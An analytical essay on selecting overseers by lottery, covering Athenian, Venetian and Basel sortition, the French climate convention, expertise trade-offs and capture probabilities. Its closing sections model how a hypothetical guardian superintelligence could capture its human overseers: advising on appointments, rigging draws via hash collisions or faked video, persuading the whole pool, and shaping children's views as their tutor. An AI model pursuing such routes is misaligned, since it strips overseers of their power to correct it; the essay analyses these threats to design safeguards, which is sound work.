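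The convention's treatment of the carbon tax is the best evidence that its members could defy the experts. Most of the experts who discussed the tax recommended it, and 72 of the 136 members who answered a questionnaire at the first session favoured it. Some members objected so strongly that the convention took the national tax off its agenda. The episode also shows that pressure can come from inside a panel. The objectors may have persuaded the others, or the others may have wanted to avoid a fight.

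At the end, the members voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks and approved 43. Support was at least 85% for every approved block except one, a lower speed limit on motorways, which got 60%. The technical advisers had given the members a rough estimate of each measure's effect, from low to high, only days before these votes. Nobody had worked out whether the measures together would reach the 40% target. The large majorities could reflect genuine agreement, but they could also result from all the members relying on the same advisers.

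Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers did not take away the members' freedom to choose. Their observations support this but cannot show how different the proposals would have been under another committee, because there was no second convention to compare. Their surveys are also incomplete, with between 111 and 136 members answering the questions at the first session but only 63 to 65 at the last. Landemore is one of the report's many co-authors, so some of the observers had a stake in the idea. The French think tank Terra Nova accepts in its assessment, *Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020), that such heavy use of experts risks letting them dominate, but considers this better than leaving the members poorly informed.

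The organisers did not select members by their attitudes to climate change, and Giraudet (2024) reports that the members were greener than the public, though not clearly more left-wing. He attributes this to voluntary participation. This difference makes the effect of the briefings harder to judge, since some members would have supported strong measures anyway.

The convention also gave some members a political career. The organisers did not publish their surnames, but members could speak to the press, and about a dozen became well known. At least six later joined leading parties and ran for office, and some won seats. Nobody has shown that these ambitions affected their votes. Still, nine months of public attention was long enough for randomly chosen citizens to develop the career interests that a lottery is supposed to exclude. Members of a jury that sat for a week would have much less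 opportunity to develop them.

### Sequestration, short terms, secrecy and parallel panels

Sequestering a panel, or isolating it until it has decided, makes it hard for outsiders to deliver bribes, threats or misleading news. Venice sequestered the electors of its doge. Because members have to leave their jobs and families, a long sequestration excludes everyone who cannot get away. Isolation also makes members more dependent on the people inside. A member who cannot make a telephone call or search the internet may be unable to find out that the official briefing is false. Letting members put written questions to experts chosen by each side can reduce this danger. Bagg expects milder measures from criminal trials, such as media blackouts and monitoring after the trial, to be enough for most oversight juries.

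Short single terms give outsiders less time to get to know the members, and nobody can offer the members reappointment. But Landa and Pevnick point out that shortening the term strengthens the permanent staff. New members rely on the staff for information, and staff who dislike a decision can delay it until the members have gone. Longer terms give members time to learn how the staff operate, but also more time to build relationships with lobbyists. Bagg's jury avoids much of this dilemma because its question is narrow enough to answer in days, though officials could still be slow to carry out the verdict.

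A short term does not prevent a company from rewarding members afterwards. The state could forbid former members to work for any company affected by their decision, but this would be unfair to people who had not volunteered. A nurse who had served on a jury that decided a hospital company's case might be unable to find work in her town. Publishing the jobs that former members later take would be less harsh. A sudden job offer from a company that had benefited from the decision would look more suspicious for most jurors than for a retired regulator.

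Another defence is to keep the members' names secret until they have decided. A briber then has to get the names from an insider or wait for a member to approach him. If the names come out afterwards, members may still fear revenge or hope for a reward. Permanent secrecy would reduce both, but the public could never see whether a member later received a job as a reward. A secret ballot also helps, because a briber cannot easily check whether he got the vote he paid for, unless the vote was unanimous.

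Keeping the panel members' names secret makes it harder for the public to check that the organiser seated the people whose names came up, or that none of them had a conflict of interest. The organiser could publish a hash of the names before the panel meets and release the names later, as in the commit-and-reveal draw. Independent auditors would have to check for conflicts in the meantime, and an attacker could try to get the names from the auditors.

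Organisers can also put the same question to several panels that have no contact with one another. A commenter on the Equality by Lot post *Lafont* (2020) argues that people would trust a panel if experiments showed that the outcome would be the same whichever citizens were drawn. Parallel panels would test this directly, but they would need more members, rooms and staff.

Separate panels are more useful against a problem that affects one room, such as a dishonest facilitator or a member who dominates the discussion. A single larger panel is a better defence against a corrupted pool. If an attacker controls 30% of a large pool, he has about a 0.7% chance of winning majorities on at least two of three panels of 15, but only about a 0.2% chance of winning a majority on a single panel of 45.

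If all the panels hear the same slanted briefing, they will probably agree, and their agreement will make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Each panel therefore needs its own team of briefers and facilitators, preferably chosen by different bodies. A large gap between the panels' votes would then be a sign that one of the teams had influenced the result.

A difference between two small panels is only weak evidence that their briefings influenced them. If the public is evenly divided, two panels of 50 will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time, even with identical briefings. With 200 members on each panel, this would happen only about one time in twenty.

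The organiser also has to decide in advance what to do if the panels disagree. Requiring every panel to approve a proposal makes it very hard for an attacker to force one through, but he can block a proposal by controlling just one panel. If he controls 30% of the pool and there are three panels of 15, he has about a 14% chance of controlling at least one.

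## The cost in expertise

A lottery that stops an outsider from choosing a friend also stops an honest appointer from choosing the most capable candidate. Socrates made this complaint about Athens, according to the *Memorabilia* of his follower Xenophon. His accuser said he taught young men to despise the constitution by calling it foolish to choose the city's rulers by lot. The argument was that nobody would choose a pilot, builder or flute-player that way, although their mistakes do much less harm than mistakes in government.

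The loss of expertise depends on how much the candidates differ in ability, how well anyone can measure the difference, and how much ability the task needs.

### The ablest candidate and the average one

Suppose ability in the pool follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and is measured in standard deviations from an average of 0. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 44 is more than two above it. A person drawn at random has an expected ability of 0.

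To find the expected ability of the best of n candidates, write Φ(x) for the share of people below x. The best candidate is below x only if all n are, which has a probability of Φ(x)^n. The average of this distribution is

E(best of n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The answer is 1.54 standard deviations for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred, so having ten times as many candidates improves the winner by less than one standard deviation.

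An organiser can keep much of this gain by ranking the candidates and drawing lots among the best of them.

| Method, with 100 candidates | Expected ability of the person chosen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw from the best 50 | 0.79 | 32% |
| Draw from the best 10 | 1.73 | 69% |
| Draw from the best 3 | 2.20 | 88% |
| Take the best | 2.51 | 100% |

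These figures assume that the organiser can rank the candidates perfectly. A test's validity, r, is the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. A candidate who scores z standard deviations above average is expected to perform only r × z standard deviations above average, because high scores are partly luck. An imperfect test therefore multiplies every figure in the middle column by r.

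Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed the research on hiring methods in 2022 and estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, have a correlation of about 0.42 with job performance, the highest of the common methods they compared. At that correlation, the top scorer among 100 candidates is expected to perform only about 1.05 standard deviations above average, and someone drawn from the top ten about 0.73 above. Choosing by lot from the top ten therefore lowers expected performance by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with more than three-quarters under a perfect test. Overseers are probably harder to test than most employees, because the disasters they prevent are harder to count than, for example, a salesman's sales.

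### Weighing incompetence against capture

The break-even rule from the discussion of Stone's theory becomes simpler if everything is measured from the value of a random pick. If an honest appointer's choice is better than a random pick by g, a captured appointer's is worse by L, and the appointer is captured with probability c, the draw does better when

c > g/(g + L)

If g is 1.5, roughly the gain from a perfect test of ten candidates, and L is 6, the threshold is 20%. With a test of validity 0.42, g falls to about 0.65 and the threshold to about 10%.

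L can be much larger than g because a captured overseer is worse than an incompetent one. A captured overseer will approve whatever her patron wants, including dangerous proposals that an incompetent one would sometimes block by accident.

A draw from a shortlist may beat both direct appointment and an open draw, depending on how far a captured committee can stack the list. With 100 candidates and a perfect test, a direct appointment gains 2.5 and a draw from the top ten gains 1.7. Suppose a captured committee is willing to include only three of its patron's friends among the ten, and the other seven are as able as usual. The draw is then worth 0.7 × 1.7 − 0.3 × 6, or about −0.6. Overall, the shortlist draw does better than direct appointment once the risk of capture exceeds 13%, and better than an open draw until the risk reaches 74%.

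If the committee can fill all ten places with the patron's friends, as the Medici nearly could, drawing from a shortlist is never better than direct appointment. A friend of the patron gets the post under either method, and an honest committee gives up the certainty of appointing its best candidate without gaining any protection against capture. In this case, the shortlist beats an open draw only if the risk of capture is below 22%.

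The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It measures ability relative to the pool's average, so the result depends on who is in the pool. Choosing someone by lot to perform an operation, for example, would work if the pool contained only surgeons but not if it contained all adults. The model also uses only averages, but if a task needs someone at least one standard deviation above the mean, 84% of random picks will fail at it. Finally, it assumes that nobody influences the person drawn, although an inexperienced overseer may depend heavily on whoever briefs her.

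The probability of capture, c, is also the hardest number to estimate. An attacker will spend more to capture a more powerful office, so c and L tend to rise together, and a successful attacker leaves little evidence for estimating c.

### The offices Athens filled by election

The Athenians partly agreed with Socrates. Demont notes that, besides their generals, they elected the treasurers of the military and festival funds and the superintendent of the springs. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that democracies fill every office by lot except those that need "experience and skill". The superintendent was presumably elected because keeping water flowing to a dry city took technical knowledge.

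Generals fit the model fairly well. A bad one could lose an army, and his earlier campaigns gave voters some evidence of his ability. The Athenians could also re-elect a general who did well, and they elected Pericles fifteen years in a row. A disloyal general could also do enormous harm, which should count in favour of a lottery, but the whole Assembly chose the generals, and it was much harder to capture than a single appointer.

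Socrates once held an office filled by lot. In 406 BC he was serving on the Council when the Assembly wanted to try a group of elected generals in a single vote for failing to rescue sailors after the battle of Arginusae. Trying them together was illegal. Xenophon's *Hellenica* reports that all the councillors presiding that day gave in to threats except Socrates, who refused to put the motion to a vote. The Assembly condemned the generals anyway and executed six of them.

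Socrates needed no special skill to see that the motion was illegal. The other presiding councillors also objected to it at first, but they lacked the courage to hold out, and a test of expertise would not have given it to them.

### Leaders drawn at random in the laboratory

Some experiments suggest that choosing a leader at random can improve a group's work. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam and colleagues (1998) gave small groups a survival task, in which members typically imagine they are stranded and agree which supplies matter most. Some groups had a leader picked at random, while others had one the members chose informally or the top scorer on a leadership questionnaire. The groups with random leaders did best, although their members thought their own group less effective. In a second experiment, they also did better than groups with no leader, and their members kept more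 closely to the group's decision.

Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who have won a selection may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of common purpose, which would be a cost of competition. But the experiments provide little evidence about the cost of losing expertise, because a leadership questionnaire does not test knowledge of survival. If the questionnaire barely predicted performance on this task, choosing a leader at random sacrificed almost no expertise.

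Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), measured how much competence is lost when leaders are chosen by lot. They put 864 students into groups of six and gave everyone 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. Another third drew a leader by lot from all six members, and the rest drew one from the top three scorers. Leaders chosen by score answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers on average. Leaders drawn from the top three answered about 3.5 more, and leaders drawn from the whole group answered 1.5 more.

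A normal distribution predicts these results quite well. The best of six people is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the other five average 0.25 below it, so the gap is 1.52. One standard deviation in this experiment was 4.6 answers, so the top scorer should have led the others by seven answers. A leader drawn from the top three should have led by 3.9. Leaders drawn from all six should have had no lead on average, and Berger and colleagues attribute the 1.5-answer lead they actually had to imperfect randomisation.

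Each leader then divided some money. She could give each of the six members 210 units, or take the default of 220 for herself and 190 for each follower. She could also keep 270 and leave the others 130 each, or keep 370 and leave them 10 each. The selfish options also reduced the total, from 1,260 units under the equal split to 420 under the most selfish one.

Berger and colleagues define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people, and measured overconfidence by how far a leader overestimated her own quiz score. They report that drawing leaders by lot from a shortlist significantly reduced hubris. However, the lottery seems to have affected which leaders were selfish more than how many were. The reported correlations imply that about 15 of the 48 leaders chosen by score took a selfish option, against about 14 of those drawn from the whole group and 13 of those drawn from a shortlist.

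The experiment also provided no way to weigh competence against abuse, because the leaders never used their knowledge. Berger and colleagues weigh the two in a formal model, and prove that a well-designed mixture of competition and lottery always works better than competition alone. They assume that the random element removes whatever triggers the bad behaviour, and this assumption most needs evidence.

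### Basel's professors and councillors

The Swiss city of Basel tried such a mixture for most of the eighteenth century. About 60% of the eighty professors who taught there between 1600 and 1700 came from fifteen local families, according to the University of Basel's *The dispute over privileges*. Favouring relatives probably reduced expertise too. Across Europe before 1800, scholars who taught at the same institution as their fathers tended to publish less than others.

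Berger and colleagues describe how, from 1718, candidates for a chair had to prove their qualifications to the university's governing body. If two or three were eligible, a lottery decided between them. If more than three were eligible, a lottery divided the professors into three groups, each group chose a candidate by secret vote, and a final lottery picked one of the three.

The best-known loser was Daniel Bernoulli, whose later book *Hydrodynamica* gave the study of moving fluids its name. Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Bernoulli, Daniel* (2008) records that he lost the draw for the chair of anatomy and botany in 1721, and that he also missed the chair of logic through bad luck. He went to St Petersburg, where he did his most creative work, and applied to Basel three more times before he got a chair in 1732. Under such a system, even a candidate who reaches every shortlist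 of three has a 44% chance of losing the first two draws.

Basel also lost Leonhard Euler, the most productive mathematician of the century, because of its expert electors rather than the lottery. Euler applied for the chair of physics in 1727, when he was under twenty and had few publications. According to *Leonhard Euler, seine Heimatstadt und ihre Universität* (Gehr and Mattmüller, 2010), only one elector, his teacher Johann Bernoulli, voted for him, so his name never reached the draw.

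Both cases show a weakness of the bell curve as a model of scientific talent. A few researchers produce much of the most valuable work, so the loss from missing the best candidate can be far greater than the table shows. The value of an overseer's work is probably more limited, because the most she can do is stop everything that ought to be stopped.

The University of Basel declined during the same century, though there is no good evidence that the lottery caused this. Its *Endless discussions about reform* describes a crisis that affected most universities at the time. In 1724 Basel's professors blamed low salaries and a lack of support from the city.

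Basel filled its political offices in a similar way from 1718, which allows a broader test. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) compares it with Zurich, a similar city that considered lotteries and rejected them. After the reform, council seats were less concentrated among leading families in Basel than in Zurich, and more merchants reached Basel's secret council, which in effect governed the city. Basel's revenue per head from taxes on trade also rose relative to Zurich's. *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals* (Doehne and Rost, 2026) studies 22,017 male citizens of Basel. Being born or marrying into the right family had increasingly helped a man into his first political office, but this advantage faded under the lottery.

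Basel's councils therefore do not seem to have become incompetent, though tax revenue is an indirect measure of competence. The comparison also involves only two cities, and Basel did not adopt the lottery by chance. Its clergy supported reform, while Zurich's defended the government.

The lottery also changed who wanted a political career. Geweke and Rost write that fewer men set out to become full-time officials, because no amount of effort could secure a particular post. Merchants, who had businesses to fall back on, benefited. This may have suited a trading city, but it would be a serious problem for an office that takes ten years of training, because few people will train that long for a one-in-three chance of getting the post.

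### Juries and deliberative polls

Juries provide far more evidence about the decisions of people with no training. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges to record how they would have decided the cases before their juries. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, counting each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% and harsher in 3%.

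Much of the 78% agreement could have arisen by chance. The judges would have convicted in 83% of the trials and the juries convicted in 67%, so they would have agreed in 61% even if their decisions had been unrelated. Most of the disagreements were jury acquittals, largely because judges favoured conviction so often. Juries departed from the judge in about 23% of the cases where the judge would have convicted and about 18% of those where the judge would have acquitted, so the figures are weaker evidence of lenient juries than they appear.

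Kalven and Zeisel also found that juries disagreed with the judge no more often in complicated cases than in simple ones, which suggests that jurors usually understood the evidence. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2005, with about 300 trials in four places, and found a similar rate of agreement. Neither study shows who was right when judge and jury disagreed.

Jurors also get a lot of help. Lawyers present the best case for each side, the judge excludes misleading evidence, and the jury has to answer only a few narrow questions. A panel without this help might do much worse.

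James Fishkin's deliberative polls survey ordinary people before and after a weekend of briefings and discussion to test whether they can learn about a policy. About 300 people attended the first British poll, on crime, in Manchester in 1994. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in 2002 that the participants answered significantly more factual questions correctly afterwards.

Participants in these polls clearly learn something, but the quizzes are short and cover subjects the organisers chose. Someone who had absorbed a slanted briefing could score just as well. Remembering facts about prisons is also much easier than judging whether an expert's forecast of crime is sound.

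### Can a diverse group beat the ablest?

Some defenders of sortition argue that a lottery may increase expertise overall, because a varied group can solve problems that a group of the ablest individuals cannot. They rely on a theorem and a simulation that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004.

The theorem concerns people who take turns to improve a solution. Suppose four plans are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the starting plan is chosen at random. Ann can turn the 10-point plan into the 30-point one and the 20-point plan into the 40-point one, but she cannot improve the 30-point plan. Ben can only turn the 30-point plan into the 40-point one. Working alone, Ann reaches 35 points on average and Ben 27.5.

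Ten people who all think like Ann still average 35, because they all get stuck at the same plan. Ten people drawn by lot from a large pool in which half think like Ann and half like Ben will reach 40 points unless all ten think alike, which happens about once in 500 draws. The less able pool of Anns and Bens therefore produces a better team than the Anns alone.

Hong and Page prove that a randomly chosen group can outperform a group of the best individuals when no individual can always find the best solution, every inferior solution has somebody who can improve it, and the pool is large enough. In their simulation, each problem was a circle of 2,000 random values, and each problem-solver searched it with a different set of three step lengths. Ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5 out of 100, and the ten best individuals reached 92.6.

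In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore used this result to argue that many ordinary people can deliberate better than a few experts. Nobody knows in advance which perspective a political problem will need, so she thinks it is safer to include many of them, for instance by drawing an assembly by lot.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. A large enough pool contains many copies of the ablest person, so the "best" team consists entirely of those copies. The random team is large enough to include everyone it needs, and the assumptions guarantee that these people can always find the best solution together. The theorem therefore compares one person's ability with that of the whole pool. Thompson also argued that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulation's results.

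The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulation against this last charge in 2019, arguing that diversity does explain the random groups' success. But that year Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed that the result depends on the type of problem. In the original simulation the values on the circle were completely random, so a solver who did well on one problem had little advantage on the next. When they made the values vary more smoothly, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best performers could beat random groups.

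Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show ordinary people will beat experts in practice. Real experts are not clones, and an appointer can choose able people who think differently. But experts with the same training may all miss the same thing, which is a real danger that the theorem identifies.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the best plan and recognises an improvement on sight. Neither assumption is safe on a panel that an outsider is trying to influence. If Ann's side cannot tell that Ben's 40-point plan is better than the 30-point one, they may reject it. The best of 15 randomly chosen people is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, about as able as someone drawn from the top ten of 100, but the panel benefits from her ability only if the other 14 can tell that she is right. They usually can if she has solved a puzzle whose answer is easy to check, but if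 she is predicting whether a new kind of reactor will fail, they may follow whoever sounds most confident.

### Tasks for lay panels

A panel's size affects its accuracy in the same way it affects the risk of capture. A larger panel is more accurate on questions that ordinary people get right slightly more often than not, and less accurate on questions where they tend to make the same mistake. In practice, members hear the same evidence and influence one another, so size matters less than it would if each member judged independently.

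Lay panels suit questions that people can judge once each side has explained its case. They can decide whether a contractor bribed an official, whether a laboratory followed its published safety procedure, or whether witnesses contradicted one another. They can also decide which risks are worth taking if experts agree on how large the risks are, since an engineer's willingness to accept danger is no more correct than anyone else's. Bagg's oversight juries would mostly face such questions.

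Lay panels are a poor choice for work in which the members have to produce the answer themselves, such as flying an aircraft, designing the safety test for a reactor or estimating how likely an untried design is to fail. They are also unsuitable in an emergency that leaves no time for a briefing. The same applies to Socrates' pilot, because a ship in a storm needs somebody who already knows how to steer.

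For technical oversight, an organiser can draw names from a pool of qualified specialists, such as all licensed engineers with ten years' experience. This keeps most of the expertise and prevents an appointer from choosing a particular ally. But if most people with the right experience work, or hope to work, for the industry they would oversee, the attacker may start with a majority of the pool on his side. A random draw would then usually give him a majority of the panel.

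The organiser could also divide the work. Specialists drawn by lot would estimate the risk and publish their reasoning, other specialists would look for mistakes in it, and a lay panel would decide whether to allow the project. The lay panel could then refuse a project that every specialist had an interest in approving. It would still struggle to notice an error that all the specialists had missed or agreed to hide, and would struggle much more if the project's designer were far more capable than any of them.

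## A superintelligence and the selection of its overseers

The people who tried to corrupt the lotteries of Athens, Venice and Florence had limited money and had to keep their bribes secret. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might have neither problem. A guardian superintelligence is one whose task is to protect humanity and which formally answers to human overseers. Nobody has built one, so the claims below about its motives rest on argument rather than evidence.

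In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes a similar arrangement, which he calls bounded superintelligent authority. A constitution limits the AI to particular tasks, such as watching for threats to human survival. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, because otherwise the constitution would be pointless.

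### Why a well-meaning guardian might want a say

Suppose the guardian, an AI charged with protecting people, has a plan to stop an epidemic, and two people are candidates for a seat on the body that must approve it. One understands the plan, and the other distrusts anything she cannot follow. The guardian predicts that the second candidate's vetoes will lead to 100,000 deaths, so it has a strong reason to get the first appointed. Its prediction may even be right, but overseers are there for the cases in which the guardian is wrong. If it has misjudged the epidemic, it will probably also misjudge which candidate understands the epidemic.

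The guardian may not need to interfere with selection, because people may ask it for help. A committee with thousands of applications to read would welcome an assistant that could read them all in a minute. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one area of policy after another to a superintelligence because it did well in the last. People could hand over selection in the same way, letting the guardian first summarise applications, then rank the applicants, then train those who succeed.

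An adviser tends to think well of people who reason as it does, so a guardian that advises on appointments could tilt the result without planning to. For example, a board of five might be chosen from candidates who are evenly divided over the guardian's plans. If the guardian's advice raises the chance that each new member supports those plans from 50% to 65%, the chance of a supportive majority rises from 50% to 76%.

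A guardian might also decide to stay out of the selection. Rost thinks a sufficiently capable AI could conclude for itself that it should accept correction, since it would govern better if people trusted it. Such an AI might refuse to recommend anyone, but people would find it hard to distinguish from an AI that was hiding its influence. Sincere restraint would also be difficult if the same system answered most of the public's questions about politics, because even a refusal to answer can affect what people think.

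### How AI developers choose overseers in late 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has a trust of five people that helps choose its board and is supposed to keep the company to its mission. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. A later Anthropic announcement adds that they do this "in consultation with Anthropic". In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in early October that the trust agreement was not public, so it may contain further rules.

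Under Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing, the trust fills three of the seven board seats on its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect three more directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must agree. The founders will probably control that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one founder, company president Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. The people the board oversees will therefore have a say in who gets the deciding seat.

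The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can go on to work there. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. His departure shows the remaining trustees that such a move is possible, which is the kind of career prospect that worries Bagg, though it does not show that Cuéllar had been lenient as a trustee.

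In the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Сизов (2026) writes that a safety committee at OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, has the final say on releasing new models. In September OpenAI's foundation gave a seat on its board and on this committee to Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control. Christiano had also been one of Anthropic's first five trustees, so the two companies have recruited from the same small circle of specialists. OpenAI has also recruited from outside that circle. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) reported that it added the chief executives of two banks to its boards in July.

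None of these bodies draws its members by lot. Companies also usually hire their own outside auditors, and governments mostly appoint the officials who supervise an industry. Meta, Facebook's parent company, brought together 6,000 randomly selected users to discuss rules on cyberbullying in virtual worlds, according to Fortune (2023), but they did not oversee an AI.

The organisation DemNext argues that selection by lot should underpin the governance of AI. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes several juries drawn by lot, each with its own subject, such as safety or the economy, and another jury to settle conflicts between them. Vergne writes that random selection "shields against capture". Whether it would shield against capture by a superintelligence depends on how the superintelligence went about it.

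### Influence on an appointer

An AI seeking sympathetic trustees at Anthropic would have to persuade only a few people, all of whose names are public. It could study everything they had written and wait for a vacancy. A lottery removes this opportunity because nobody chooses the overseers. If the AI spent years winning over 1,000 people in a pool of 50 million, the chance that any of them would sit on a panel of 101 would be about one in 500.

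The argument for choosing overseers by lot applies to any attacker, however clever, because cleverness does not help anyone make a fair draw favour particular people. The limited historical evidence also supports it, since sponsors in Athens and Basel found it harder to place their friends when officials were chosen by lot.

A lottery would still leave some people with discretion, because someone has to decide who belongs in the pool, keep the register and hire the people who brief the panel. If they relied on the guardian's advice, the guardian could regain much of the influence the lottery had taken away, as Florence's rulers did by controlling the list of names. An organiser could choose these people by lot too, but someone would still have to write the rules. It would be safest to write them before the guardian existed and make them hard to change.

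### Interference with the draw

A superintelligence might try to rig the draw instead. Each way of protecting a draw depends on a different assumption, and some would hold up better than others against a very intelligent attacker.

| Method | What has to be true | How a superintelligence might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in paper envelopes | At least one party picks at random and keeps the number hidden | Spy on every party, or persuade them all to pick predictable numbers |
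| Numbers committed by hash | The same, and the hash function has no exploitable weakness | Find new mathematics |
| Dice before witnesses | The witnesses control the dice and the room | Tamper with the dice, or fake the video for people elsewhere |
| Certified quantum randomness | Nobody can simulate the quantum programs fast enough | Find a faster method of simulation |
| Entangled photons | The laboratory's clocks and records are sound | Tamper with the equipment |

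Methods that rely on a difficult calculation are the most worrying, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at mathematics. Human mathematicians have already broken once-trusted hash functions. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, which had been a standard hash function for two decades. A party that can do this with suitable texts can commit to one code and later choose which of two numbers to reveal. Newer hash functions have no known weakness of this kind, but that is evidence only about what human attackers can do.

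Dice are a crude way to draw lots, but a superintelligence can't change how they land without something or someone in the room. Witnesses can bring their own dice and keep electronic devices out, and neither precaution requires them to understand the superintelligence's mathematics. People watching from home have less protection, since a superintelligence could probably make a convincing video of a roll that never happened. They would have to get the result from a witness they knew.

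An organiser can also combine dice with sealed numbers, so that an attacker has to defeat both methods. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 people. The parties put their envelopes on the table, and nobody opens them until the witnesses have rolled the dice. If the roll is 731 and the sealed numbers add up to 394, the total is 1,125. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 125, so person 125 is chosen. The result is random if the dice are fair, even if every party cheated. If the dice are loaded, the result is still random as long as one party was honest and whoever loaded the dice could not read the sealed numbers.

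Precautions like these may make the draw the hardest part of the procedure for a superintelligence to attack, but it could instead try to influence the people in the pool.

### Influence on everyone

Bribing a whole population is too expensive to be practical, but persuading it might be feasible. An AI that already talks to most of the population can, with little extra effort, give each person a slightly different impression of its plans. Nobody has to keep a secret, because the people it persuades will sincerely believe what they say.

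Suppose 40% of adults would side with the guardian on a disputed plan, and after a few years of conversations with it, 55% would. Only one in four of its former opponents has changed sides, but this shifts a randomly drawn panel as much as the slanted briefing did in the earlier example.

| Members of the panel | Chance of a favourable majority at 40% | Chance at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 21% | about 65% |
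| 101 | about 2% | about 84% |
| 1,001 | less than one in a billion | about 99.9% |

The second column of chances assumes that nobody cheats in the draw. A random sample still reproduces the population's beliefs, however they were formed. The calculation is mathematically sound, but the 15-point shift is an assumption.

Requiring a supermajority would help for a while. If the guardian needed two-thirds of the votes, or 68 of 101, its chance of winning with 55% of the population's support would be less than 1%. If it persuaded 70% of the population, its chance would rise to about 76%. A higher threshold therefore means the guardian has to persuade more people, which gives everyone else more time to notice.

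### A model of common influence

Larger panels are safer because their members' errors tend to cancel out, but only if those errors are at least partly independent.

Suppose the guardian has one message that might sway everybody, such as an argument nobody can answer or a forged piece of evidence that nobody can detect. It works with probability r. If it works, the guardian captures the panel whatever its size. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − r, only the ordinary risk remains that the draw happens to pick too many of the guardian's supporters. Call this sampling risk T. Then

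P(capture) = r + (1 − r)T

Let 30% of the pool support the guardian and let r be 10%. For a panel of 15, T is about 5%, so the total risk is about 14.5%. For a panel of 101, T is almost zero and the total risk is 10.001%. An even larger panel could bring the risk closer to 10% but never below it. Requiring several panels to agree would not bring it below 10% either, because the message would sway all of them.

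Rost makes a similar point about checks on institutions. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question and replace its governors. One check can make up for the weakness of another because legislators understand enough to tell whether the bank is doing its job. Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would weaken together, because they all depend on its overseers' ability to evaluate it.

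The assumption that one message sways everybody is extreme, since even governments that controlled every newspaper have had dissenters. If the message instead has a 20% chance of working, and raises support for the guardian from 40% to 55% when it does, the chance of a majority for the guardian is about 30% on a panel of 15, 18% on a panel of 101 and 20% on a panel of 1,001. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the panel slightly increases the danger, because the guardian becomes more certain to win if the message has worked.

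No one can yet estimate r for a superintelligence. There is some evidence that human organisers can influence a whole panel at once, as the French climate convention's committee did when it chose the topics.

Vergne's proposal would introduce another kind of common influence, because his jurors could use AI assistants to translate evidence, look for hidden counter-arguments and run simulations. If every jury used the same assistant, a flaw in it could mislead them all, and the jury that settles conflicts between them might see no conflict. He wants the assistants to be open-source so that people can inspect them. Inspection would help against a crude bias, but probably much less against a superintelligence that had helped to write the assistants.

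### The guardian as a teacher

Children have fewer settled opinions than adults, so a message aimed at them has less to compete with. Parents would have good reason to want a superintelligence as a tutor, since it could teach any subject patiently and at the right level. It would then be educating the people from whom later lotteries draw its overseers.

The guardian's choice of history lessons could affect pupils' opinions even if every lesson were true. A history course has to leave most things out. If it spent several weeks on disasters that officials could have prevented by acting sooner, and only an afternoon on disasters that caution prevented, pupils could conclude that overseers should worry more about delay than about haste. The guardian might choose these examples because it sincerely thought they were the most important.

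Suppose people are eligible to serve from age 18 to 78, and each year the oldest sixtieth of the pool leaves and a new sixtieth enters. Suppose also that 40% of those who grew up before the guardian would side with it, compared with 70% of those it taught. When its first pupils turn 18, support for the guardian starts to rise by half a percentage point a year. It reaches 50% after twenty years and 55% after thirty, when a panel of 101 drawn by lot would have a majority that favours the guardian about 84% of the time.

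A yearly survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so nobody could reliably detect the change from one year to the next. By the time the change was obvious, many of the people deciding whether it mattered would be the guardian's former pupils. The figures are invented, and pupils often rebel against what their teachers tell them. The example shows only that a teacher with a modest but lasting influence would not need to act quickly.

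### Telling persuasion from education

An increase in support for the guardian does not prove that it has manipulated anyone. If its plans are good, people who learn more about them should support them more often, just as people who learn how a vaccine works may become more willing to take it. A rule against changing anyone's mind would therefore also prevent the guardian from teaching people.

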